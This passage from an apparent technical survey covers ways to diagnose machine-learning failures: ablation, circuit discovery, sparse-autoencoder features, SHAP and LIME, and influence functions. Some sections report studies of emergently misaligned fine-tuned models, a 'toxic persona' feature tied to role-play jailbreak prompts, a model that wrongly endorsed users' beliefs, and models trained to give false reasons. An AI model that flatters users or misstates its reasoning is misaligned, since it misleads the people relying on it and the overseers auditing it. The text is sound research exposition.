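Yavuz found similar redundancy in trained language models by testing all 4,096 combinations of neurons in each group of 12. The full group was rarely necessary. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest combination that changed the preferred answer had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two combinations with no neuron in common could each do so. This happened more often when the model was less confident, though Yavuz chose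 the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

The finding bears on a well-known demonstration by the company Goodfire, which Yavuz recounts. Removing 18 neurons from the much larger model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a *Lion King* riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 after this removal, compared with 0.91 after Goodfire removed 18 random neurons instead. This shows that the group mattered, but not that the model needed all 18 or that no other group could have had the same effect. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's neurons.

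### Parts that seem to repair each other

Suppose one part of the network adds 2.0 to the lead of "50" over "5". When the investigator removes it, the later layers restore 1.4, so the lead falls by only 0.6. The effect measured by ablation is therefore less than a third of what the part contributed directly.

When part of a network is ablated, or disabled, other parts may compensate, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described it in language models, where another layer compensated after one attention layer was ablated. It appeared even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so might be expected to encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it for individual attention heads in several models, but called it imperfect and noisy. Possibly 30% of it came from a normalisation step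 that rescales the activations after a head is ablated.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this repair comes from some later parts that always counteract an earlier part, in proportion to its signal. A true backup would do nothing until the earlier part failed. In the invented example, the later layers would already be subtracting 1.4 in the normal run. Removing the part takes away both its 2.0 and the opposing 1.4, so the lead falls by 0.6.

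To distinguish constant opposition from a backup, they changed the signal gradually. Constant opposition should weaken in a straight line as the signal shrinks, while a backup should stay flat until the signal falls to some level and then switch on. In four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights, they tested 81 later neurons and other directions, selected because they promote or suppress words for true and false. The contributions of 68 changed reliably with the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the response at two others with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. In this task, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the effect they examined.

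This is good evidence for constant opposition in true-or-false judgements, but the lines hold only within the signal's normal range, and other smooth curves might fit as well. Where the account is right, the ablation result of 0.6 is still a correct measure of how the output would differ without the part, while 2.0 is a measure of what the part itself wrote. An investigator has to report which of the two they measured.

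### How many tests a search needs

Testing parts in pairs would reveal that A and B are redundant, because removing both changes the output. But 10,000 neurons form 49,995,000 pairs, and testing them all at 1,000 tests a second would take about 14 hours. Testing every group of three would take about five years, and every group of four about 13,000 years. Large language models have far more than 10,000 neurons.

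Attribution makes the search for single parts much cheaper by estimating effects instead of measuring them. Backpropagation gives the slope of the output with respect to every activation in a single pass. The investigator multiplies each slope by the change they would have made:

estimated effect = slope × (replacement value − actual value)

If a feature's activation is 3, its average is 1 and the slope of the error is −0.2, replacing the activation with the average should raise the error by about 0.4. This estimate is accurate only if the slope stays roughly constant between the two values, and redundant parts violate that condition. For example, if the output is 1 whenever A + B is at least 1, and A and B are both 1, a small reduction in either doesn't change the output. Both slopes are therefore zero, and attribution misses both parts.

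It is natural to hope that a better algorithm would remove the problem. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved limits on that hope for ordinary layered networks. They considered several tasks that an investigator might set:

- Find a circuit, no larger than a given size, that produces the network's answer on its own.
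- Find a small group of neurons whose removal changes the answer.
- Find a small group whose patched values carry an answer from one input to others.

All of these problems are NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP, which most specialists doubt. Accepting a circuit close to the smallest or keeping the network shallow doesn't make the problem tractable in general. A circuit that must match the network on every possible input is probably even harder to find than one for a single input. Adolfi and colleagues suggest this as one reason circuits that pass tests on a dataset can fail elsewhere.

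These are worst-case results, so finding the cause of a particular failure in a trained network may still be feasible, since training might produce networks with helpful structure. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. They also prove that some more modest tasks are feasible, such as finding a circuit that gives the right answer and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. An investigator could put the neurons in a fixed order, check whether deleting the first half changes the answer, and keep halving the interval in which the change occurs. With 10,000 neurons this takes about 14 runs, if deleting all of them changes the answer. The resulting circuit may still include thousands of neurons that it doesn't need.

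Checking a short list of suspected neurons is also feasible. The time needed to find out whether any combination of them breaks the behaviour can grow exponentially with the length of the list but more slowly with the size of the network. Testing every combination of Yavuz's 12 neurons takes 4,096 tests, and 30 neurons would take more than a billion.

These proofs still hold after OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete logic problem, needs exponential time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the new algorithm doesn't speed up NP problems in general, because translating some of them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Whether P equals NP remains open. The algorithm could still help investigators in some cases, since Adolfi and colleagues show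 that many questions about a single input can be translated into logic problems of this kind.

### Whether there is one explanation to find

Even with unlimited computing power, an investigator might find several circuits that explain the same behaviour equally well. Méloux and colleagues tested this on small networks trained to compute logical functions, where they could check every candidate. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), they found several error-free circuits in one network, several interpretations of one circuit, and several algorithms that matched one network's internal causes. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network. The usual criteria therefore don't guarantee a unique explanation. The study leaves open whether stricter criteria would, as they do in some other cases, and how far the result extends to large models.

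*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a proof that large networks can have several circuits that share few parts but perform the same task almost equally well. The proof relies on the number of possible subsets of parts, which is over a billion for just thirty parts. If each subset's contributions add up to between −10 and 10, dividing that range into steps of 0.001 gives 20,000 steps, so at least one step must contain more than 50,000 subsets. When the right answer leads by a clear margin, such small differences in the total don't change the output. The proof does not show that every behaviour has alternative circuits or that a given search will find them.

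In practice, different searches find different circuits. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on a standard task where the model must work out which of two people receives something. The searches varied in choices such as the ablation method and the measure of success, with every option taken from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour arises and how widely it spreads. Two usable circuits led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the circuits, placed the behaviour in the early layers and described it as widely distributed. The next, from 28%, placed it in the late layers and described it as concentrated in a few components.

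Much of this disagreement arises because the settings affect the size of the circuits. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only by whether they lay in early, middle or late layers, the circuits still disagreed 27% of the time, versus 38% for random circuits of matching sizes. The searches therefore detect something real about the model, but two competent investigators could still file contradictory reports. The study covers one small model and one task.

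The disagreement would matter less if the circuits were different descriptions of the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports this for Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion weights. Searches on varied inputs for the same task returned circuits that had different parts but could replace one another. Mahale, however, found almost no agreement in function between circuits, with a score of 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the inputs while Mahale also varied the method of analysis.

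The explanation also depends on the size of the chosen parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) studied five language models and found that circuits made of large components, such as whole layers of neurons, were consistent across examples of a task but nearly the same for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples. An investigator could therefore get a stable explanation that would fit almost any failure, or a precise one that fits only the case at hand.

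### The same question put to an additive model

In an additive model, the investigator can find the cause by reading the list of terms, as with the asthma term in the invented pneumonia example. Rerunning the model without a term gives exactly the same result as subtracting that term's contribution, because no later layer can compensate for its absence. A model with 10,000 terms has 10,000 contributions, and the effect of removing any two terms is the sum of their contributions.

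Redundancy can still occur, but it is easy to see. If a hospital admits patients who score above 1, and a patient's score comes from two terms that contribute 2 each, removing either term leaves a score of 2. The patient is still admitted. The investigator can see from the list of terms that either one was enough, without having to test combinations.

Reading a model's terms or ablating its neurons can explain the model's predictions, not the real-world outcomes. For example, either method can show why a model gave asthma patients a low risk of death, but finding out why those patients survived requires other evidence.

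### Faults traced to a feature

An investigator may not need a complete or unique circuit. Finding one internal feature that strengthens or weakens the bad behaviour when changed can be enough to fix a fault. Researchers at OpenAI have done this in large models, and their work is the best argument that an opaque model's failures can be diagnosed.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad material makes it behave badly in many unrelated situations. The paper used a sparse autoencoder to compare the features of GPT-4o before and after such fine-tuning. It then steered the model with the features that had changed most, by adding each feature's direction to the activations or subtracting it. The feature most effective at making the original model misbehave, which the paper named "toxic persona",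 responded most strongly in the model's original training text to quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also active on prompts that try to get round a chatbot's restrictions by having the chatbot play a different character.

The fine-tuning had also weakened other features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes several related to a helpful assistant and reports that steering showed a causal link between them and good behaviour. So the fault seems to have involved both strengthening one kind of character and weakening another.

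This method needs a healthy version of the model for comparison, and the features that change most are not necessarily the ones that cause the fault. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, found a way to start from the faulty model alone:

1. They collected prompts to which the model sometimes replied badly and sometimes well, and paired a bad reply with a good one to the same prompt.
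2. They used attribution to estimate how much each of about two million features had favoured the bad reply over the good one, and averaged the results over all pairs.
3. They took the 100 features with the largest difference and steered models with each of them.
4. Another language model, GPT-5, graded the new replies.

One model had learned to give inaccurate health information and then misbehaved more broadly. Another endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The researchers had 35 pairs of replies for the first fault and 148 for the second. In both cases, they found more features that could increase or reduce the fault by using attribution than by using the earlier method.

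The same feature ranked highest for both faults, wrong health advice and excessive agreement. It responds to heated political argument, and steering the model with it produces aggressive and extreme replies, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it "provocative". An investigator who had examined only the training examples or the bad replies would have had little reason to connect the two faults.

How much of the behaviour these findings explain is harder to say, because the reported figures measure different things:

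| Intervention | Result | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Removing 18 neurons (Goodfire, as told by Yavuz) | Probability of "Scar" is 0.24, against 0.91 after removing random neurons | One answer to one riddle |
| Swapping the values of one or two neurons (Ahmad and colleagues) | True-or-false verdict loses 53–57% of its strength | Ordinary judgements in four models |
| Adding the "provocative" feature (Dupre la Tour and Mossing) | Misalignment rises by 53%, wrongful endorsement by 40% | Separate models without the fault |

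Only the figure from Ahmad and colleagues is a share of a behaviour the model already had, and that behaviour wasn't a fault. The 53% and 40% show that the feature can produce each fault in a healthy model, but not how much of the fault it causes in the faulty one. The relevant test for that is to suppress features in the faulty model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing did this and found many features whose suppression reduced the bad behaviour, which suggests that the "provocative" feature was not the whole cause.

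Human judgement also affects which features are kept. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), a later study that uses the same kind of comparison, takes the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each subject area. It then selects from these by hand, giving priority to features whose descriptions mention things like toxic content, manipulation or refusal. This is a reasonable way to shorten a long list, but it could exclude a feature that caused the fault if the feature's description sounds harmless.

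An investigator could try the attribution method on the chatbot that recommended 50 mg. If the same prompt sometimes produced "5" and sometimes "50", the investigator could pair the correct replies with the wrong ones, then suppress the suspect features and check whether the wrong dose became less common. A feature found this way would explain the chatbot's tendency to give the wrong dose. If the chatbot always answered "50", there would be no correct replies to compare, and the investigator would have to patch in values from a similar question that it answered correctly.

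## Testing an explanation before relying on it

Searching a network's internals takes time and requires access to its weights, so investigators often start with a post-hoc explanation. Such explanations are easy to produce and often look convincing, but they can misdescribe the computation, as ProPublica's model of COMPAS may have done. An investigator has to test an explanation before basing a finding on it.

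### How the common methods work

A *local surrogate* is a simple model that imitates an opaque one near a single case. The program LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's record, runs the network on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The slopes of the linear model are the explanation. They can mislead if the network behaves differently for patients slightly less like this one. For instance, if predicted risk jumps at age 65, a surrogate fitted to records close to a 60-year-old's may show no effect of age.

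*Shapley values*, which the program SHAP estimates, divide a prediction among the inputs. Suppose the average predicted risk is 10% and one patient's is 12%. Revealing only the patient's age moves the prediction to 24%, and revealing only their asthma moves it to 6%. If age comes first, it adds 14 points and asthma then removes 12. If asthma comes first, it removes 4 points and age then adds 6. Averaging the two orders gives +10 for age and −8 for asthma, which together make up the 2 points above average.

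A *saliency map* highlights the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. The simplest kind uses backpropagation to compute each pixel's gradient, which is how much a small change in that pixel would alter the classifier's score. Guided backpropagation also discards negative gradients as it works back through the network. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

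A language model can also *state its own reasons*. If an investigator asks the chatbot why it recommended 50 mg, it will answer, but the answer may not match the computation behind the recommendation. The same is true of the reasons that OpenAI's agents wrote down during the Hugging Face attack.

### What a Shapley value leaves open

Suppose a model's predicted risk depends only on heart rate. The risk is 30% at 40 beats a minute, falls to 5% at 75 and rises to 30% at 130, with an average of 10% over all patients. Heart rate gets a Shapley value of +20 percentage points for patients at both 40 and 130, although a faster heartbeat would lower the predicted risk for the first and raise it for the second. For a patient at 60, where the predicted risk is 10%, the Shapley value is zero even though the risk is still falling as heart rate increases.

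People do misread the values this way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite an analysis of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. They proved that this kind of inference can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers every method with two properties, which SHAP and integrated gradients both have:

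- *Completeness*: the values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.
- *Linearity*: in an additive model, each input gets the value it would get if its curve were the whole model.

Suppose someone uses one of these values to decide between two descriptions of the model near a case, such as "raising this input raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". Then:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

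Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when it is absent. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. Flipping a coin gives a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 1.

Suppose the heart-rate model's curve stays the same near 40 beats a minute but is raised elsewhere until the average risk is 30%. The Shapley value at 40 then drops from +20 to zero. Changes far from the case can therefore produce any Shapley value alongside any local behaviour.

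The theorem assumes that the input can vary around the case being explained and that the comparison data include values outside that range. It also assumes a class of models flexible enough to combine any local behaviour with simple pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks usually meet the flexibility condition, but linear models don't, and these methods give correct answers for them. The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't show whether training produces such misleading networks.

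Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether the explanations showed if raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

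Changing the input and running the model again is more reliable. If the output can change no faster than the input, their formula implies that five random queries have a 92% chance of detecting that a 5% change in one input can move the output by 1%. Detecting such an effect from ten inputs changing together, such as the pixels of a watermark, takes roughly 20,000 queries.

### Saliency maps of untrained networks

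In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the maps. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels. In both tests, a map that explains what the original network learned should change substantially.

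Randomising the weights changed the maps from plain gradients but left those from guided backpropagation almost the same. The guided backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained model. Integrated gradients was harder to judge by eye. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had been randomised, although the positive and negative values no longer matched those in the original map.

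Later work qualified these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tested that leave gradients unmodified respond to randomised weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the choice of task can distort the check. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. A method may therefore fail the original check partly because of the test images. Passing shows only that a map depends on the model, and the map may still describe the model incorrectly. Researchers still use the check, even on classifiers designed to be interpretable, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

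### Hidden rules and false reasons

Researchers can judge an explanation more easily when they know the right answer. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a 2-billion-weight language model, each to follow its own hidden rule. Every input describes a car, a film or a request to an AI system in ten fields, such as price or colour. Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of these fields to answer yes or no. A third of the models learned to give the true rule as their reason, a third learned to give a false reason based on entirely different fields, and the rest learned only the answers.

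An automated investigator was given ten inputs with the model's answers, along with the output of at most one tool. GPT-5.1 described the apparent rule, and GPT-4.1 used that description to predict the model's answers to 90 new inputs. To get a model's reasons, the researchers started its reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it continue. The table shows the percentage of answers predicted correctly, with 90% intervals of about ±2 points.

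| Added to the ten examples | Models trained on answers only | Models trained to give true reasons | Models trained to give false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP, a modified gradient method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens, which reads word scores from inner layers | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
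| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the models for their reasons worked better than any internal tool when those reasons were true, but slightly worse than using the examples alone when they were false. Someone investigating a real failure usually doesn't know whether the model's reasons are true. When true reasons were unavailable, gradient methods improved on the examples alone by 2.6 to 4.7 points, and the other internal tools gave no reliable benefit.

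Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much any internal tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information that the tool's output provides about the model's answer to a new input, beyond what the examples, the stated reasons and the input already provide. It is measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A gain of 5 points requires at least 0.005 nats. If the stated reasons already determine every answer, I is zero and no tool can help. In a benchmark that lets investigators ask the model, an internal tool may therefore get credit for information that was available without it.

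The limit assumes that the investigator makes the best possible use of the information, so a tool could also fail because GPT-5.1 used it badly. To check this, Zhong and colleagues examined the tools' raw scores on the car task. Whether a field was part of the rule explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, but about 2% or less of the variation in scores from the logit lens and the sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders came from the original model, before anyone planted a rule in it, so they may have lacked features for the new behaviour.

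Even RelP's advantage was modest. A program with no access to the models' internals scored 78.5% on the models that gave false reasons, almost the same as RelP. This program searched for decision trees that fitted the ten examples and combined their answers by vote. It had the advantage of being designed for rules that were decision trees. When a rule used four fields, RelP scored only 60.8% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score about 50%.

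The investigator in the experiment couldn't choose its own questions or change activations and rerun the model, so the experiment doesn't test the kind of steering that linked OpenAI's "provocative" feature to misbehaviour. But a small model with ten clearly named fields should be much easier to diagnose than a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose.

### Explanations as predictors

If an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, someone should be able to predict the model's output from it. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turned this idea into a score:

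1. They compute Shapley values for many training cases and plot each input's values against the input itself.
2. They average the points within narrow ranges to get one curve per input.
3. For a new case, they read off the height of each curve and add the heights to a constant.
4. They compare the totals with the opaque model's predictions.

They fit only the constant, so the predictor cannot make up for a poor explanation by learning from the data. They treated LIME similarly and also tested partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction as one input varies.

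On 13 real tabular datasets, the SHAP predictor accounted for 80% of the variation in the opaque models' predictions, partial dependence for 70% and LIME for 54%. SHAP's lead depended on correlations between inputs. On artificial data with independent inputs, partial dependence was slightly better, as the researchers' theory predicted.

As a control, they shuffled the values along each curve, and every predictor then did worse than always predicting the average. The same control also revealed weaknesses in established scores for explanations. On one of these, called infidelity, the intact explanation scored better than the shuffled one in only 35% of cases.

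They also measured how well each predictor ranked the real outcomes in the eight yes-or-no datasets:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Opaque models, average of four | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the data | 0.900 |
| Curves from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Curves from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model fitted to the data | 0.883 |
| Curves from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer conclude that an opaque model with explanations performs well here, because it is more accurate than the additive model and its explanations convey nearly as much about the task. Their argument is reasonable for someone who mainly wants good predictions and a general idea of what drives them.

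The case is weaker for someone who has to explain a failure. The 0.895 measures how well the explanation predicts real outcomes, not how well it describes the opaque model, and a linear model that uses nothing from the opaque one does nearly as well, at 0.883. The 80% figure is more relevant, but it means the explanation doesn't account for a fifth of the variation in the opaque model's predictions. Part of that fifth comes from interactions between inputs, which separate curves can't show and which probably give the opaque model much of its advantage. If an interaction caused the failure, the explanation would miss it.

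The additive model's curves, by contrast, account for all of its predictions. Rudin objected that explaining an opaque model leaves people with two models to troubleshoot. These results support the objection, because an investigator has to ask whether the model or its explanation is wrong. The additive model avoids this problem, but its AUC in this study was 0.017 lower than the opaque model's. The gap might be smaller with a stronger interpretable model, since this one had no pair terms. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their score cannot determine whether people can audit or contest a decision.

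### Five tests for one explanation

Suppose the pneumonia network sends home anyone with a predicted risk below 5%, and it predicted a 4% risk for the patient with asthma who later died. The investigator concludes from SHAP that the asthma entry lowered the score. The investigator then writes a rule for when asthma changes the decision between home and hospital, and tests both the rule and the method that produced it. The results are invented.

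| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict unseen cases | For 172 of 200 other patients with asthma, the rule correctly predicts whether changing asthma to "no" reverses the decision. Always answering "it doesn't" is right for 140. |
| Intervene on the named cause | Changing asthma to "no" raises this patient's risk from 4% to 9%. Changing any of 20 other entries moves it by less than 1 point. |
| Run a nonsense control | In 20 networks trained on shuffled outcomes, SHAP ranks asthma as the most protective entry once. |
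| Repeat with new seeds | Ten SHAP runs on the deployed network agree. After retraining from ten new random starts, seven networks show the asthma pattern. |
| Plant a known fault | An analyst using SHAP detects 17 of 20 planted faults and wrongly reports a fault in 2 of 20 clean networks. |

The rule correctly predicts the network's output for 86% of unseen patients, compared with 70% for the simple guess, so it contains information about the network. The investigator should write down the predictions before running the network, to avoid adjusting the rule to fit the results.

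The intervention gives the strongest evidence about this patient, but the altered record should describe a plausible person. If the intervention removes the asthma diagnosis but leaves a prescription for an asthma inhaler, the training data may contain no similar record.

The nonsense control checks whether the method would have pointed to asthma no matter what the network had learned. Pruning failed a similar check when it found a circuit for a nonsense pronoun task in a sparse language model.

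Repeating the analysis separates randomness in SHAP from differences between networks. Suppose the three networks without the asthma pattern rely instead on inhaler prescriptions, which nearly always accompany asthma. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated like this, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking must put asthma first for one network and prescriptions first for another, so it can't be the same for both. The finding about the deployed network can still be true, but the disagreement between networks suggests that deleting the asthma column and retraining might leave the fault in place.

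Planting faults measures how reliable the analyst and the method are together. Here they detect 85% of faults and raise false alarms on 10% of clean networks, so a positive finding multiplies the odds of a fault by 8.5. If the investigator initially thought a fault of this kind was 20% likely, the finding raises that probability to 68%. However, with only 20 planted faults, the true detection rate could be as low as 62%.

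A second analyst should examine the same networks using only their predictions, a control described in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021). If that analyst also detects 17 faults with two false alarms, the explanations have not improved fault detection.

### Whether people find planted faults

Planted faults can also test whether interpretable models make failures easier for people to diagnose. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, came close to such a test. They corrupted some copies of a dataset by replacing the ages of 10% of high earners with the average age. Online workers then had to decide whether the data behind a model contained the fault. Each group of 20 people saw different information:

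| Information shown | Correct answers (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| SHAP values | 67.4% (±11.5) |
| Contributions from an additive model | 64.4% (±7.2) |
| LIME values | 48.0% (±5.4) |
| Predictions only | 40.7% (±5.2) |

SHAP and the additive model both helped, but the study did not show that the additive model helped more. With groups this small, either could still be more than 10 points better than the other. The participants also knew which fault to look for, whereas an investigator normally has to work out what kind of fault there is.

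In another task, participants judged whether raising an input would raise the model's output. They were right 69% of the time with LIME, but did no better than guessing with SHAP or the additive model's contributions. A reader could easily make the same mistake with the heart-rate example. In an additive model, an input's contribution to a single prediction does not show whether raising that input would raise the output, though the input's full curve does.

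People may also ignore the explanations they get. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) found that the 54 participants in its study recognised defective models mainly from wrong predictions, even when they had explanations.

Seeing how a model works can make its mistakes harder to notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the model's weights. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it overpriced an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the weights corrected this error less than those who did not.

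Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. When the researchers pointed out which apartments were unusual, the difference almost disappeared. People who saw the weights also corrected the model better in an experiment where they made their own estimates first. An investigator could likewise write down what a sensible model should have predicted before looking at the explanation.

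These participants were members of the public making quick estimates, not investigators with weeks to study one failure. Experience probably matters. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) studied 23 data scientists and found that curiosity drove novices' use of interpretability tools, while experts valued efficiency and were more cautious.

A direct test would plant the same faults in an interpretable model and in an equally accurate opaque model with explanations, then count how many trained investigators diagnosed correctly in each. None of these studies did this, so there is still no direct evidence that people diagnose failures more often when the model is interpretable. If each investigator diagnosed one fault, researchers would need about 330 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct diagnoses from 65% to 75%.

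## Tracing a failure back to training

An intervention inside a network can show that a feature raised the score of "50 mg", but not why the model learned to use that feature for the wrong dose. A leaflet in the training data may have contained a misprint, a scanner may have dropped the decimal point from "5.0 mg" in thousands of documents, or someone may have poisoned the fine-tuning data. Any of these could produce similar weights, and each weight is the total of a huge number of small adjustments, with no record of which example prompted which. The cause matters for the repair because suppressing the feature fixes only this model, and the next one trained on the same data may learn the error again.

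### The retraining test

The most direct test is to train the model again without the suspected data, keep everything else the same, and compare:

effect of the data = failure rate after training on everything − failure rate after training without the suspected data

The investigator should also train a model without an equally large random set of documents, in case losing any data has the same effect.

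In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran the main comparison on small language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. In one experiment, they removed training sentences in which a word such as "anymore" appears with the negation it normally needs, as in "I'm not playing anymore". The largest model trained on all the data scored the correct sentence higher in 86% of test pairs. The model trained without those sentences did so in 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the model trained on all the data had learned the rule mostly from them.

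Facts were harder to remove. One model had learned roughly 113 of the 601 facts that its training text supported well. For each of these, the researchers deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both names in the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, or either name if the names were rarer. The retrained model lost only 52 of the facts, probably because other text pointed to the same answers. So a failure that persists after retraining doesn't rule out the removed data as a cause, because that data and the remaining text may each have been enough to produce the failure.

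### What retraining costs

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token. Steerling-8B has about 8 billion weights, and Madsen and colleagues trained it on 1.2 trillion tokens and then another 150 billion, which comes to about 6.5 × 10²² operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take 45,000 hours to do this. The figures in the table are based on an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour and an assumed length of 1,000 tokens per document.

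| Test | New training runs | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one suspected group of documents | 1 | 45,000 | $90,000 |
| Train ten models with the group and ten without | 20 | 900,000 | $1.8 million |
| Remove every document in turn | 1.35 billion | 61 trillion | $120 trillion |

A developer could afford to test one well-founded suspicion about a model of this size, but nobody could search for the cause this way. A single run would cost $90 million for a model that took 1,000 times as much computing power. The test is much cheaper if the suspected cause is in the fine-tuning data, because the developer only has to repeat the last stage, starting from the finished base model.

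### The influence function

Training data attribution tries to estimate the result of retraining without doing it. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought one such estimate from statistics to modern machine learning. It follows from four steps:

1. Each training example has a gradient, which describes how its error would change if the weights moved slightly. When training has reached the lowest average error, the gradients of all n examples cancel out.
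2. Removing one example upsets this balance, so the weights move until the remaining gradients cancel again.
3. The distance they move depends on the curvature, which measures how quickly the gradients change as the weights move. High curvature means that the other examples resist the change. The shift is therefore the removed example's gradient divided by the curvature and by n. With many weights, the curvature is a matrix, and dividing by it means multiplying by its inverse.
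4. The gradient on the test case converts this shift in the weights into a change in the output.

Together, these steps give the influence function:

change after removing an example ≈ (1/n) × gradient on the test case × inverse curvature × gradient on the training example

A small example is a model with a single weight, which is the dose it always recommends. It is trained on 99 documents that give 5 mg and one faulty document that gives 50 mg. Minimising half the squared error sets the weight to the average, 5.45 mg. The gradient on the faulty document is 5.45 − 50 = −44.55. The curvature is 1, and the gradient on the test case is also 1 because the output is the weight itself. The formula predicts that removing the faulty document will change the dose by −44.55/100, or about −0.446 mg. Retraining without it changes the dose by −0.45 mg.

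The estimate gets worse when the removed data make up a larger share of the training data. With four correct documents and one faulty one, the formula predicts a change of −7.2 mg, but the true change is −9 mg. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) points out that removing a whole group of examples can likewise move the weights too far for the formula, which is a problem for an investigator who suspects thousands of documents.

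### What deep networks break

The derivation assumes that the training loss has one lowest point and that training reaches it. A deep network's loss has many low points, and developers usually stop training before it reaches any of them. The curvature may then be zero or negative in some directions, which leaves no usable inverse. Researchers therefore add a constant to the curvature, a step called damping, which also keeps the estimated weights close to the original ones. They also have to approximate the curvature matrix, because for a model with 8 billion weights it would have 64 billion billion entries.

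Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much each source of error contributes to the gap between the influence-function estimate and actual retraining. Most of the gap arose because the estimate starts from the trained weights instead of new random ones, damping keeps it near those weights, and training had not finished. In most networks, the errors from the linear approximation and from inverting the curvature matrix were at least ten times smaller.

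Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions estimate fairly accurately how a trained model would change if someone adjusted it to drop one example while keeping its weights and its other predictions about the same. This estimate is useful for finding mislabelled examples, but less useful to an investigator who wants to know whether a model trained without the example would have failed.

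### How well the estimates match retraining

Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual effects in an image network with only 2,616 weights. The estimates were less accurate in larger networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared estimated rankings of influential examples with rankings obtained by retraining. For the hardest test image of a handwritten digit, the correlation was 0.87 in a small network but 0.22 in ResNet-50, a much deeper one. On the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet, the correlation was below 0.15.

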